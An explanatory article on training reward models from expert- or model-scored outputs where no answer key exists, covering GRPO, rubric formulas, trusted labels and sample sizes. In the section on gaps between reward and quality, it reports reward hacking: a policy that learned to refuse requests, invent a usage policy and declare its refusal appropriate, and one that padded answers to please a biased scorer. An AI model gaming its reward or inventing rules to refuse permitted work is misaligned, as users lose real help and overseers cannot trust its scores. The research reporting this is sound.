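# Training Reward Models on Scored Model Outputs Where There Is No Answer Key

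## What it means to train a reward model on scored outputs

A reward model scores the outputs of another model, which is then trained to produce outputs with higher scores. Developers of large language models use reward models late in training, once a model already writes fluent text, to make its answers more accurate, more useful or safer. They often don't need one for arithmetic and programming, because a short program can compare a number with an answer key or run code against tests. But much of what people want from language models, such as explanations of a diagnosis, research summaries and informal proofs, has no answer key, and no simple program can measure its quality. For this kind of work, developers have experts or strong language models score a sample of outputs, then train a reward model on those scores to predict the scores of other outputs.

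### The parts and the cycle

Suppose a developer wants a language model to write better long answers to medical questions, such as what a parent should do about a toddler's three-day fever. The *policy* is the model being trained. The *scorer* assigns the original scores, and it can be a physician, a language model with marking instructions, a panel of models or a checking program. The *reward model* learns from those scores and then supplies rewards while the policy trains. *Ground truth* is the real medical quality of an answer, which the scores should track whether or not anyone can observe it. *Trusted labels* are a small set of judgments reliable enough to test or correct the scorer, such as verdicts that several specialists reached independently.

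A scorer can score one answer on its own (*pointwise* scoring) or judge which of two is better (*pairwise* scoring). It may use a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria that often applies to a single prompt. For the fever question, a rubric might give points for asking the child's age and for naming the signs that call for emergency care, and take points away for recommending aspirin. HealthBench, a public test built on medical conversations, has about 48,000 such criteria from clinicians, according to *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). A *scalar* reward model outputs only one number, while a *generative* reward model is a language model that writes an assessment before it gives a score.

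The developer samples several answers from the policy to each of many questions, has the scorer grade them, and trains the reward model to predict the grades. The policy then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. As the policy changes, its answers become less like the ones used to train the reward model, so the developer repeats the process with answers from the updated policy.

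Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, ran this full cycle once in mathematics. They sampled 16 answers per problem from Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and had the much larger GPT-OSS-120B mark each one correct or incorrect. They trained a 32-billion-parameter generative reward model on a balanced set of 18,774 examples and used its scores to train the small model. The small model's average accuracy on five mathematics competitions rose from 35.2% to 43.4%.

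### Tasks with and without a check

How much a developer needs a reward model depends on the task. *Verifiable* tasks have answers that a simple program can check. *Hard-to-verify* tasks have a right answer that is difficult to check, such as a formula that can be written in many equivalent forms. *Non-verifiable* tasks have no single right answer. Medicine has all three kinds. A standard drug dose is verifiable, a diagnosis from a long case history is hard to verify, and the best way to explain that diagnosis to a frightened parent is non-verifiable.

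Fixed rules can't check the answers to many exam questions. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that only 60.3% of the mathematical questions in a set of real exam questions had a single numerical answer that fixed rules could check. Across many subjects the share was 45.4%. Fixed rules also fail on complicated answers. Aggarwal and colleagues collected 168 cases in which math-verify, a popular checking program, disagreed with OpenAI's o3 model about whether two answers were equivalent, and human labels agreed with the program in about 6% of them. Answer keys contain mistakes as well. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, and found 16 whose reference answer was wrong or physically impossible.

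Even a perfect check of the final answer does not test the reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a solution that sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get x = −827, and on the next line states x = 73, which is correct. How often correct answers come with flawed reasoning varies with the model and the problems. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), human checkers reviewed 117 correct answers to olympiad-style problems and found sound reasoning behind only 49.6% of them. Yeadon and colleagues had three frontier models of 2026 write 237 physics solutions. Of the 154 with correct answers, 24 contained a false step. That count includes false steps the conclusion did not depend on, so the share of arguments that fail is lower.

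A reward for the final answer reinforces everything the policy wrote on the way to it. A policy that names the right antibiotic for a bad reason gets the full reward, and the same reasoning may lead it to the wrong antibiotic for the next patient. Giving the scorer the right answer does not fix this. When Yeadon and colleagues gave eight language models the certified answer, the models caught many more errors in solutions with wrong conclusions, but there was no evidence that they got better at finding errors in solutions with correct conclusions.

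### How the method developed

Between 2017 and 2022, researchers built the first reward models for language models by having people compare pairs of outputs and training a scalar model on their preferences. They then trained policies against these reward models, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) established its classic form. Human comparisons are expensive, and they go out of date when the developer's criteria change. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, had a language model judge outputs against a written list of principles, replacing part of the human labelling.

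In 2024 and 2025 attention moved to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks answers and the developer needs no learned reward model. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, attributes much of the recent progress in reasoning models to this change. He argues that developers could train for longer because a fixed rule is harder to exploit than a learned reward model. But the need for a rule also limited RLVR largely to mathematics and code. Since 2025 researchers have tried to extend its gains to other fields with rubrics and generative reward models. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), traces how rubrics were first used to evaluate models and later to train them. Developers now combine these approaches within one model. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a language model trained with verifiers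 for tasks with checkable answers, a pairwise generative reward model for open-ended tasks and a rubric-based judge for research reports.

### How scores change the policy

Much of this work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that DeepSeekMath introduced in 2024. The policy generates a group of answers to the same prompt. Each answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the reward model scores four answers to the fever question at 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.22, so the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training makes the first two answers more likely and the last two less likely, with the most weight on the first and last.

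Only differences within the group matter. A reward model that marked all four answers 0.1 too high would produce the same advantages and do no harm. But rewards of 0.53, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.47 would also produce the same advantages, because the differences are divided by the standard deviation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that this division gives more weight to prompts on which the rewards hardly vary. When four answers are about equally good, a learned reward model's small errors therefore push the policy as hard as a real difference in quality would.

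### Why train a reward model at all

Without a reward model, the scorer would have to mark every answer during training, and physicians could not mark that many. Aggarwal and colleagues trained their policy for up to 1,000 steps, each with 32 prompts and eight answers per prompt, for a total of up to 256,000 answers. They had trained their reward model on fewer than 19,000 answers.

When the scorer is a language model, the obstacle is usually money or speed. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) reports that grading 1,000 HealthBench answers with Claude Opus 4.6, one criterion at a time, cost $133.20. At that rate, grading a run with 96,000 answers would cost about $12,800. Some scorers are also too slow to use in a training loop. *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* (2025), on a recommendation system, describes a judge that takes several steps per evaluation.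 The system's developers distilled the judge into a light reward model, partly for speed and partly because the judge's coarse categories gave the policy too little to learn from.

Replacing a large judge with small reward models can greatly reduce the compute a training run needs. In *DecomposeRL* (2026), on checking factual claims, eight 400-million-parameter models replaced a 32-billion-parameter judge. After a one-time cost of about 24 GPU-hours to train the small models, a training run needed 48 GPU-hours instead of 240, and accuracy fell from 86.3% to 85.8%. The reduction is much smaller with a generative reward model that reasons at length. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) needed four eight-GPU machines to train their policies and another four to run the reward model.

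Training can also make a reward model a better judge of the outputs it scores. Su and colleagues first used untrained models as judges in mathematics. A policy trained with rewards from a 72-billion-parameter model reached 62.7% accuracy, and one trained with rewards from a 7-billion-parameter model reached 58.8%. They then trained the small judge on 160,000 verdicts that the large one had given on a policy's answers during training, and the accuracy of the policy trained with the small judge's rewards rose to 62.5%. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for science questions. They trained a simple classifier on the internal states of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4o's verdicts as labels. Used as a reward model, the classifier produced a better policy than an untrained 8-billion-parameter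 judge, which took 10.7 times as long to judge the answers.

How well a reward model works depends partly on whose outputs it was trained on. *On-policy data* are outputs sampled from the policy being trained. With a reward model that Aggarwal and colleagues trained on such data, the policy reached 43.4%, against 41.3% when GPT-OSS-120B, the source of the reward model's labels, gave the rewards directly. With reward models trained in the same way on other models' answers, the policy reached only 41.1% and 40.4%, slightly below the 41.9% it reached with the same 32-billion-parameter model given no training as a judge. These are differences of one to three points in a single setting, but they suggest that the benefit came from the match between the training data and the policy, since the amount of judging practice did not differ.

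Calling the scorer directly is better when a cheap scorer is good enough. Plesner and colleagues found that Gemma 4 26B, an open model that grades 1,000 medical answers for $0.45, came within about one point of the best scorer they tried, averaged over medical, legal and financial tasks. However, they picked Gemma after seeing the results, and they never trained a policy on scores from Opus, the expensive scorer, so we don't know how much it would have added. Direct scoring also suits criteria that change often, because a developer can edit a prompt in minutes, whereas a reward model needs new labels.

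A poor reward model can be worse than none. Aggarwal and colleagues tried a ready-made 1.5-billion-parameter verifier on problems with complicated mathematical answers. The verifier had matched human labels in 83% of their test cases, but training with it lowered the policy's average score across several benchmarks from 13.3 to 9.5. When they called GPT-OSS-120B directly instead, the average rose to 31.8. On problems with simpler answers, the small verifier did almost as well as the large model. A developer with an affordable scorer has good reason to try it directly first, and to train a reward model when the scorer is human, slow or expensive, or when the cost of training one can be spread over many runs.

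### Why judging can improve the policy

The cycle helps only if the scores carry information that the policy can use. This depends on the *generator–verifier gap*, the margin by which a model is better at judging outputs than the policy is at producing them. In the fever example, the policy has to recall every warning sign unprompted and fit them into a clear answer, while a scorer with a physician's rubric only has to check whether the answer includes them. A reference answer, a second answer for comparison or a larger model can also give the scorer an advantage.

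Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, made the idea measurable. A generator f produces outputs with average quality J(f). A verifier g scores those outputs, which are then reweighted so that high-scoring ones count for more. The gap is the average quality after reweighting minus J(f). Suppose 40 of a generator's 100 answers are correct, and the verifier accepts 50, of which 30 are correct. Accuracy among the accepted answers is 60%, so the gap is 20 percentage points. A verifier that accepted answers at random would leave accuracy at 40% and the gap at zero.

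The gap depends on the generator, the verifier and the task, and sometimes there is none. Song and colleagues found that it grew as the verifier got stronger and shrank as the generator did. For several small models judging their own answers, it was zero or negative under almost every method of judging, even though the models solved some of the problems. Aggarwal and colleagues found that practice at judging raised the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy as a judge by about ten points, but did almost nothing for the 1.7-billion-parameter model when it practised on its own answers. Because a stronger generator means a smaller gap, a policy that improves also reduces the advantage its training relies on.

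### The two gaps between reward and quality

A reward model learns to predict the scorer's scores. A policy trained against it learns medical quality only to the extent that the scorer recognises that quality and the reward model reproduces the scorer's judgment. Errors can arise when the scorer's judgment differs from the ground truth or when the reward model's prediction differs from the scorer's judgment.

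A reward model can fail to match its scorer, or it can match a scorer that is wrong, and these errors call for different remedies. Suppose the scorer marks down answers that confuse a daily dose with a single dose, and the reward model does not. More scored examples of that mistake will probably help. But suppose the scorer gives long answers higher scores, a bias that Wolfe lists among the known faults of language models as judges. A reward model that copies the scorer perfectly will copy this bias, and the policy will learn to pad its answers. More scores from the same scorer will only reinforce the bias. *Calibration* means that, for example, outputs given a probability of 0.8 of being correct are correct about 80% of the time. A reward model that is well calibrated against the scorer's verdicts can still be badly calibrated against the truth.

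Plesner and colleagues distinguish three levels of judge. The highest is an "oracle" that always returns the true verdict, but nobody can build one. Expensive frontier models come next and serve as the reference, followed by the cheap models that give rewards during training. They stress that agreement between the cheap models and the reference does not establish that either is correct. Xie and colleagues likewise treat GPT-4o's labels as a target to imitate, not as the truth. When they checked 600 of its verdicts by hand, weighted agreement was 90.9%, and the disagreements were mostly about softer qualities such as completeness and clarity.

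In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, both gaps opened during training. They used GPT-OSS-120B as the scorer and trained smaller reward models on its scores. When the reward models gave a score without reasoning, the policy's reward kept rising while the scorer's marks for the policy's answers began to fall. This is *over-optimisation*, training past the point where a higher reward still means better output. When the reward models reasoned first, the scorer's marks rose as well, but the policy had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and add a note declaring the refusal appropriate. Both outcomes are *reward hacking*, in which the policy raises its reward through errors in the judging instead of through better work. The scorer itself misjudged the refusals, so its marks did not reveal the problem, and the researchers discovered it by reading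 the answers.

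## Finding a small set of labels that can be trusted

A scorer that makes the same mistake every time is hard to tell from one that makes none. Suppose a language model gives a high mark to any answer to the fever question that recommends seeing a doctor, whatever else the answer contains. Running the scorer again will produce the same marks, and other language models may give similar ones, because models trained on similar text often share faults. Repeating the scoring reveals random error, and comparing scorers reveals the errors they don't share. To find an error they all share, the developer needs evidence from a source other than the scorers.

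*RUBAS* (2026), a paper on training AI agents to act safely, compared rubrics that three language models wrote for 200 training tasks with a rubric that humans had revised. The rubrics produced broadly similar patterns of scores, but the human-revised one was generally stricter. The researchers concluded that human revision mainly corrected criteria that were too permissive or too vague, flaws that agreement among the three models could not have revealed.

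Trusted labels provide the outside evidence. A developer can get them from experts, from reference answers, from pairs of outputs whose ranking is known in advance, from later events, or from related tasks that a program can check.

### Expert scores on a sample

The most direct way to get trusted labels is to have experts score a sample of outputs. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) did this in *TASTE* for research proposals in AI safety, where there is often no way to measure whether an idea was good. They recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in reply to 45 prompts. For each prompt, four of the researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and stated how confident they were. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

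Before the discussions, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores after discussion. They also allowed each proposal into at most ten pairs, because one proposal would otherwise have appeared in 40 of 166. This left 92 pairs. To estimate how well a human would do on them, they compared the labels with scores from researchers who had not taken part in the labeller's discussion. The two agreed on 77% of the 85 pairs they could test this way.

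These labels took 90 hours of researchers' time, or about an hour for each pair in the final set. Four researchers scored the proposals for each of the 45 prompts, and each researcher spent 90 minutes scoring the proposals for five prompts and another 60 minutes discussing them. One reader of the authors' online post still objected that ten minutes per proposal was too little for a considered opinion.

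The filtering also removed the close cases. A set of clear cases can expose a bad scorer, but a scorer that passes may still be unable to rank two outputs of similar quality. GRPO depends on that ability because it compares several answers from the same policy to the same prompt.

Language models did poorly even on the clear cases. The best model that Baig and colleagues tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, and the other models' results could have come from guessing. Unlike the models, the researchers could discuss their judgments, so the comparison is not quite equal. In the comments on the *TASTE* post, a co-author accepted that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers after discussion.

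Fable 5 did much better on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts, getting 69% right. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same set-up, it chose the researchers' favourite in only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a prompt. Baig and colleagues attribute part of this weakness to models giving too much weight to how well a proposal answered its prompt, which the instructions had asked judges not to focus on. When they removed the prompt, accuracy on the 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points across models. Eighteen pairs is a very small sample, but GRPO relies on comparisons within a prompt, so a developer should report accuracy on these comparisons separately.

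### Written feedback from experts

An expert who spends ten minutes scoring an output can also explain the score. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested how much further a small amount of expert time goes with such explanations. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to write 1,000-word plans for the first experiment in an AI alignment research project, and Qwen3-8B, an open model, to write short stories. In both cases, a stronger model stood in for the human expert, writing a detailed assessment of each output and then giving a score. The reward model and the policy started from the same model.

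Ye and Benton first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 graded outputs. The average score the expert gave rose by 18 points for the research plans and 39 points for the stories. They treated these gains as the most that training could achieve, and measured what fraction of them methods that used fewer expert scores could recover.

The methods that used the fewest expert samples changed the reward model's prompt and left its weights alone. In the main version, the expert model turned about ten graded outputs into a rubric. On research plans, this recovered about 35% of the gain with 30 times fewer expert samples than direct training, but the same reward model recovered 39% with an ordinary grading prompt, so the rubric added nothing. The rubric did help with the stories, where it recovered up to 35% with 50 times fewer samples, compared with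 8% for the ordinary prompt.

Fine-tuning worked much better. Ye and Benton trained the reward model to reproduce the expert's written assessments, and regularly retrained it on new assessments of the policy's latest outputs. This recovered the whole gain on research plans with ten times fewer expert samples. On stories, it recovered about 80% of the gain with up to 20 times fewer samples, and all of it with three times fewer.

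The written assessments mattered more than the scores. In the story experiment, a reward model trained only on the expert's scores led to over-optimisation within 200 training steps, even after each update. A reward model trained on the written assessments alone did as well as one trained on both. A developer who pays physicians to grade answers should therefore also ask for their reasons.

These savings still leave a lot of grading. The lighter of the two fine-tuning runs on research plans began with 3,000 graded plans and added 1,500 at each update. At ten minutes per plan, a human expert would need 500 hours for the first batch. The prompt-based methods used most of their expert samples to check the reward model and only a few to improve it. Choosing between candidate rubrics for the research plans took 960 graded outputs, and each check for over-optimisation took another 100. Ye and Benton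 also tried sending the expert the outputs on which the reward model was least consistent or most mistaken, but the resulting rubrics were no better than those from randomly chosen outputs.

The study used a strong model in place of human experts to supervise a weaker model, and human experts may be less consistent. The same expert model measured the final performance, so a policy that had learned to exploit that model's faults would have looked successful. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, on two tasks.

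### Reference answers and rubrics

A reference answer lets a developer test a scorer without asking an expert to read every output. An expert works out the right diagnosis for a case history once, and the developer can then use that diagnosis to check the scorer's verdicts on any number of answers. However, the reference can be wrong, and an answer can match it despite unsound reasoning.

Non-verifiable tasks have no single correct answer, but an expert can write a reference rubric. *Rubricon* (2026) describes a method for writing rubrics automatically and tests the results against expert rubrics. A language model marks the same set of responses once with each rubric, and the researchers calculate how closely the two resulting rankings agree. Because the same model does the marking both times, the comparison will not reveal a mistake if the model misreads a response in the same way under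 both rubrics. The test measures how well the automatic rubric substitutes for the expert's, but provides little evidence of whether the marks are right.

*Rubricon* therefore includes a second test against human preferences between responses. It counts only the pairs whose rubric scores differ by more than 0.10 on a normalised scale. Like TASTE's filter, this excludes close calls, so the measured accuracy will probably be higher than the accuracy during policy training.

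### Pairs whose order is known in advance

A developer can sometimes make trusted labels without asking anyone to judge. If a physician has written a good answer to the fever question, deleting the warning signs from a copy makes the copy worse, so a sound scorer should rate the original higher. These pairs take little effort to make, but they test only for faults that the developer thought to introduce.

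Meta's researchers used this idea on a larger scale, with published expert writing as the better half of each pair. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) describes the experiment. The researchers removed the abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion from computer science papers and had a language model write a replacement of about the same length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 both wrote replacements and judged them. Depending on the combination, the judges preferred the AI version to the expert original in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. When the researchers graded with a rubric that GPT-5.6 wrote for each task, the AI version won every time, which means this grading was consistently wrong if the experts' sections really were better.

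The early rubrics tended to reward breadth and fluent prose and to penalize the human authors for deliberate omissions. The researchers corrected them with the same kind of pairs, using a method described in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), Meta's technical report. They generate model-written alternatives to expert passages, then learn rubrics that maximize the gap between the human and model scores. They train the policy with those rubrics, collect its new outputs and repeat the process until they can no longer find a rubric that separates the policy's writing from the experts'. In a preliminary check with 52 sections from 13 papers, the average human score on held-out papers went from 4.2 points below the model's to 2.76 points above it over seven revisions.

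The labels depend on the assumption that the expert's version is better, which is reasonable on average for published papers but surely not true of every related-work section. A more serious problem is that the method rewards any criterion that separates human writing from model writing, even one unrelated to quality. Without instructions about length, the model's sections were two or three times as long as the originals, so a rubric could have separated them by length alone. The researchers removed that difference, but others, such as habits of phrasing, may remain. A policy trained on a rubric that relies on them would learn to look human without necessarily learning to write well.

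Independent human judgment would help to settle this, but according to Novaknown there are only 38 blind judgments. Meta's researchers compared sections that Qwen3.5-27B wrote for their own papers before and after training, and preferred the trained model 16 times to 2. Readers of short stories preferred it 19 times to 1. Margins this large are very unlikely to have arisen by chance, even with so few judgments. But both tests compare the trained model with the same model before training, so they do not show that readers prefer the experts' sections to the AI versions, which is the assumption behind every label. Other results came from Meta's own learned rubrics, and even by that measure the method did little for Wikipedia articles, where the trained model scored 4.0 against 10 for human writing and 7.9 for GPT-5.6.

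### Outcomes that arrive later

Some judgments that nobody can check today can be checked in a year. For example, if a model forecasts whether a drug trial will succeed, the trial's result will eventually provide a label that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the forecast.

Outcomes take time to arrive, and the number needed to tell two forecasters apart can be surprisingly large. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose each event in a series has a true probability of 0.7, and one forecaster always says 0.7 while another always says 0.6. The better forecaster's average advantage is only 0.01 per question, with a standard deviation of about 0.09 across questions. It takes about 340 independent questions before the expected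 advantage is twice its standard error. By the time that many outcomes are known, the policy that made the forecasts may be several versions out of date.

Later events can also be a poor measure of an answer's quality. Most toddlers with a three-day fever recover whatever advice their parents receive, so recovery is weak evidence that the advice was good. In research, the available outcomes reflect what people chose to work on. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave language models the research literature as it stood in 2025 and asked for proposals, then measured how closely these matched what the same research communities published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals from six models, the models matched the communities' broad directions but fell far short on concrete approaches. This method produces many labels without expert grading, but it would underrate excellent proposals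 that nobody pursued and overrate popular ones that led nowhere.

### What a label means when experts disagree

When two experts prefer different outputs, one of them may have made a mistake, or they may want different things. Baig and colleagues recorded their researchers' discussions and sorted the causes of disagreement. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. A conversation can correct both kinds of error. Another 6% came from proposals that confused both researchers, and 5% from uncertainty about how far a proposal answered its prompt.

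The two largest identified causes are harder to remove. In 23% of cases, the researchers disagreed about a factual question that only an experiment could settle, such as whether a technique would work on new problems. In another 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently. No experiment could resolve that kind of disagreement, so a label on such a pair records what one expert values. The remaining 19% had other causes.

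Suppose each pair has a correct answer, and two experts each find it independently with probability *a*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)². If they agree 77% of the time, *a* is about 0.87. A perfect scorer would then match only 87% of the labels, and a scorer that matched 60% of them would be right about 64% of the time. If experts share a mistaken belief, they will agree more often without being more accurate, so 0.87 will overestimate their accuracy.

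This calculation makes no sense for disagreements about values, because there is no correct answer for the experts to find. A developer can decide whose values the policy should follow and choose the experts accordingly, or keep the split in the labels. If three of four physicians prefer the first answer in a pair, for example, the pair gets a target of 0.75. Narrower questions may also help. Two paediatricians who disagree on which answer about fever is better may well agree that one is more accurate and the other more reassuring.

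Labels from a few people also reflect their tastes. When Baig and colleagues showed language models examples of the researchers' preferences, the models often looked for simple patterns, such as which techniques a researcher liked. With ten researchers from two organisations, a scorer could learn these tastes and agree more closely with the researchers without becoming a better judge of research.

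### How much 50, 100 or 500 labels can show

An agreement rate measured on a small sample is uncertain even if every label is right. If a scorer agrees with a fraction *p* of *n* independent labels, the standard error is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side. In percentage points, that gives these margins:

| Measured agreement | 50 labels | 100 labels | 500 labels |
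|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | ±13.6 | ±9.6 | ±4.3 |
| 80% | ±11.1 | ±7.8 | ±3.5 |
| 90% | ±8.3 | ±5.9 | ±2.6 |

A scorer that agrees with 40 of 50 labels could have a true agreement rate from about 69% to 91%. Fifty labels are enough to reject a scorer that is no better than chance, but not to choose between two good ones. A developer needs four times as many labels to halve the margin of error.

Telling two similar scorers apart can take hundreds of labels. Suppose their true agreement rates are 80% and 85%. If each scorer marks a separate sample, the developer needs about 900 labels per scorer for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing both on the same outputs takes fewer labels, because the outputs on which they are both right or both wrong drop out of the comparison. If exactly one of them is right on 15% of the outputs, about 470 labels in total are enough. Ye and Benton found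 they needed about a thousand graded samples to measure clearly how well a reward model's scores tracked the expert's. About a hundred labels are often enough for calibration.

The same formula gives an interval of 50% to 70% for Fable 5's 60% on TASTE, and 68% to 86% for the human estimate of 77%. The gap is about two and a half standard errors, so it is probably real. But the 92 pairs come from only 50 proposals, and pairs that share a proposal are not independent, so the true intervals are wider.

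### Whether scoring skill carries over from checkable tasks

Because good labels are so expensive, a developer may instead test a scorer on tasks that a program can check. Thousands of checked examples are available at almost no cost, so sampling error is no longer a problem. But the results predict how well the scorer will do on other tasks only if the skill carries over. For example, a developer might pick the model that best marks drug-dose calculations and then have it mark explanations to frightened parents, assuming that it will do as well.

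Two measures of research judgment suggest caution. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models can design good experiments, a skill that can be checked against results. A model planned a series of experiments on each of eight AI research problems, and a separate coding agent ran them. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human experts' results with less than half the computing power, though the uncertainty range runs from slightly less than the experts used to less than a quarter of it. By this measure, the leading models' ability had doubled about every three months since December 2025. On TASTE, where the standard is expert opinion, nearly every model released between October 2025 and the summer of 2026 was indistinguishable from guessing.

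This tests the assumption only imperfectly, because designing experiments and judging proposals are different skills, the two studies' best models were different, and TASTE is too small to detect modest progress. Writing about *TASTE*, one of its authors said it was uncertain how well research judgment learned on checkable problems would generalise to uncheckable ones. The same author suspected that transfer was weak even between hard-to-verify tasks, since models would otherwise already be much stronger.

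A scorer's skill can fail to carry over even within one subject. Aggarwal and colleagues tried a small verifier that worked well only on math problems with simple answers. It is therefore reasonable to use scores on checkable tasks to narrow down the candidate scorers, but the developer still needs physicians to label some explanations to learn whether the top scorer can judge an explanation to a frightened parent.

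## Scoring the outputs

A developer can use trusted labels to test a scorer, but must also decide what kind of judgment to ask for. A physician or a language model can give each answer one overall grade, pick the better of two answers, compare an answer with a reference, or mark it item by item against a rubric. The choice affects how many judgments a training run needs and how much information the scores provide about each answer.

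### Four ways to score an answer

An overall grade takes the least work. The scorer reads each answer once and returns a number, often from 1 to 10. *Rubrics as Rewards* sampled 16 answers to each prompt, so giving each an overall grade would take 16 judgments per prompt. However, 16 answers can't all receive different grades on a ten-point scale, and a grade of 6 doesn't show whether an answer was inaccurate or badly organised. Overall grades work best for roughly sorting large numbers of outputs, or for qualities that are hard to break into parts, such as how moving a story is.

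A pairwise comparison can reveal a difference too small to change a grade. Comparing every pair among 16 answers takes 120 judgments, or 240 if the scorer sees each pair in both orders, a common precaution because many language models favour one position. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead compare each answer with a single baseline answer from the same policy. This takes 32 judgments for 16 answers in both orders, but allows only three rewards: 1 for winning both times, 0.5 for winning once and 0 for losing both. A comparison also records only which answer is better, so an answer can win even when both are dangerous. Pairwise comparison suits tasks such as creative writing, where people often find it easier to rank than to grade.

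Scorers vary widely in how much accuracy they gain from seeing two answers together. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested a pipeline in which one commercial model wrote a rubric and another applied it. On eight benchmarks of human preferences and similar judgments, the pipeline picked the better answer 71.3% of the time on average when it compared two answers directly, and 42.1% when it scored each alone. Guessing on pairs would beat 42.1%, so many of the failures were probably tied scores. With the open model Qwen3-8B in both roles, the figures were 58.9% and 57.3%.

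Comparing outputs with a reference answer takes one judgment per output, once an expert or a stronger model has written the reference. This method suits hard-to-verify tasks, but works less well when there are several good answers, because one that differs from the reference may lose marks. *MedRealMM* (2026), a test based on Chinese online medical consultations, therefore uses the physician's original reply only to draft a rubric. Physicians then revise or remove criteria that are too specific to that reply.

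Rubrics take the most work to prepare, because someone has to write one for each prompt. If the scorer judges each criterion separately, scoring 16 answers on an average of 7.5 criteria also takes 120 judgments. But the developer learns which parts of an answer succeeded and which failed. Rubrics suit long answers with many requirements, such as medical advice. Chen and colleagues distinguish "analytic" rubrics, which grade several qualities on a scale, from "atomic" ones, which reduce each criterion to a yes-or-no question. The rubric-writing rules of *PanCanBench* (2026), a test on pancreatic cancer, favour yes-or-no marking and require every criterion to be a complete sentence. For example, "Discuss with oncologist" is too vague because it doesn't specify who should discuss what.

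### The weighted rubric formula

With yes-or-no marks, a rubric score is usually the total weight of the criteria an answer meets, divided by the total of the positive weights:

*S* = Σ *w*ⱼ*z*ⱼ / Σ max(*w*ⱼ, 0)

Here *w*ⱼ is the weight of criterion *j*, and *z*ⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. A criterion that describes a fault has a negative weight, so an answer that meets it loses points. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains that HealthBench uses this formula with weights from −10 to 10.

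Suppose a scorer marks two answers about the toddler's fever against five criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the signs that call for emergency care | +8 | Yes | No |
| Advises seeing a doctor because the fever has lasted three days | +6 | Yes | Yes |
| Asks the child's age | +4 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains how to keep the child hydrated | +2 | Yes | Yes |
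| Recommends aspirin | −8 | Yes | No |

Answer A earns 8 + 6 + 4 + 2 = 20 points and loses 8 for recommending aspirin, which leaves 12. The positive weights add up to 20, so it scores 12/20, or 0.60. Answer B loses no points but leaves out the emergency signs, so it earns 6 + 4 + 2 = 12 points and also scores 0.60. The policy gets the same reward for both answers, even though Answer A recommends a drug that can seriously harm a child.

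A small change in the weights breaks the tie in either direction. If the penalty for recommending aspirin is 10 points instead of 8, Answer A falls to 0.50 and Answer B scores higher. If naming the emergency signs earns 10 points instead of 8, the positive weights add up to 22, and Answer A scores higher, with 14/22 (0.64) to Answer B's 12/22 (0.55). The weights determine how bad an omission is compared with a harmful recommendation, so a physician should set them for medical answers.

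An answer that recommended aspirin and did nothing else would score −8/20, or −0.40. HealthBench allows negative scores for individual answers and clips only the average over all conversations to the range from 0 to 1. A developer who uses the formula for rewards should also leave individual scores unclipped. Otherwise the aspirin answer would get 0, the same as an answer with neither useful nor harmful advice.

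The wording of negative criteria needs care. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reproduces a HealthBench criterion, worth −5, that describes failing to recommend professional help if symptoms get worse. An answer with this failure meets the criterion and correctly loses points. *Rubrics as Rewards* contains a chemistry criterion, weighted −1, that is instead worded as an instruction to avoid a certain mistake. A program that applied the formula literally would deduct a point for avoiding the mistake. According to a footnote in the paper, the criteria for common mistakes were phrased positively, so that avoiding a mistake added to the score.

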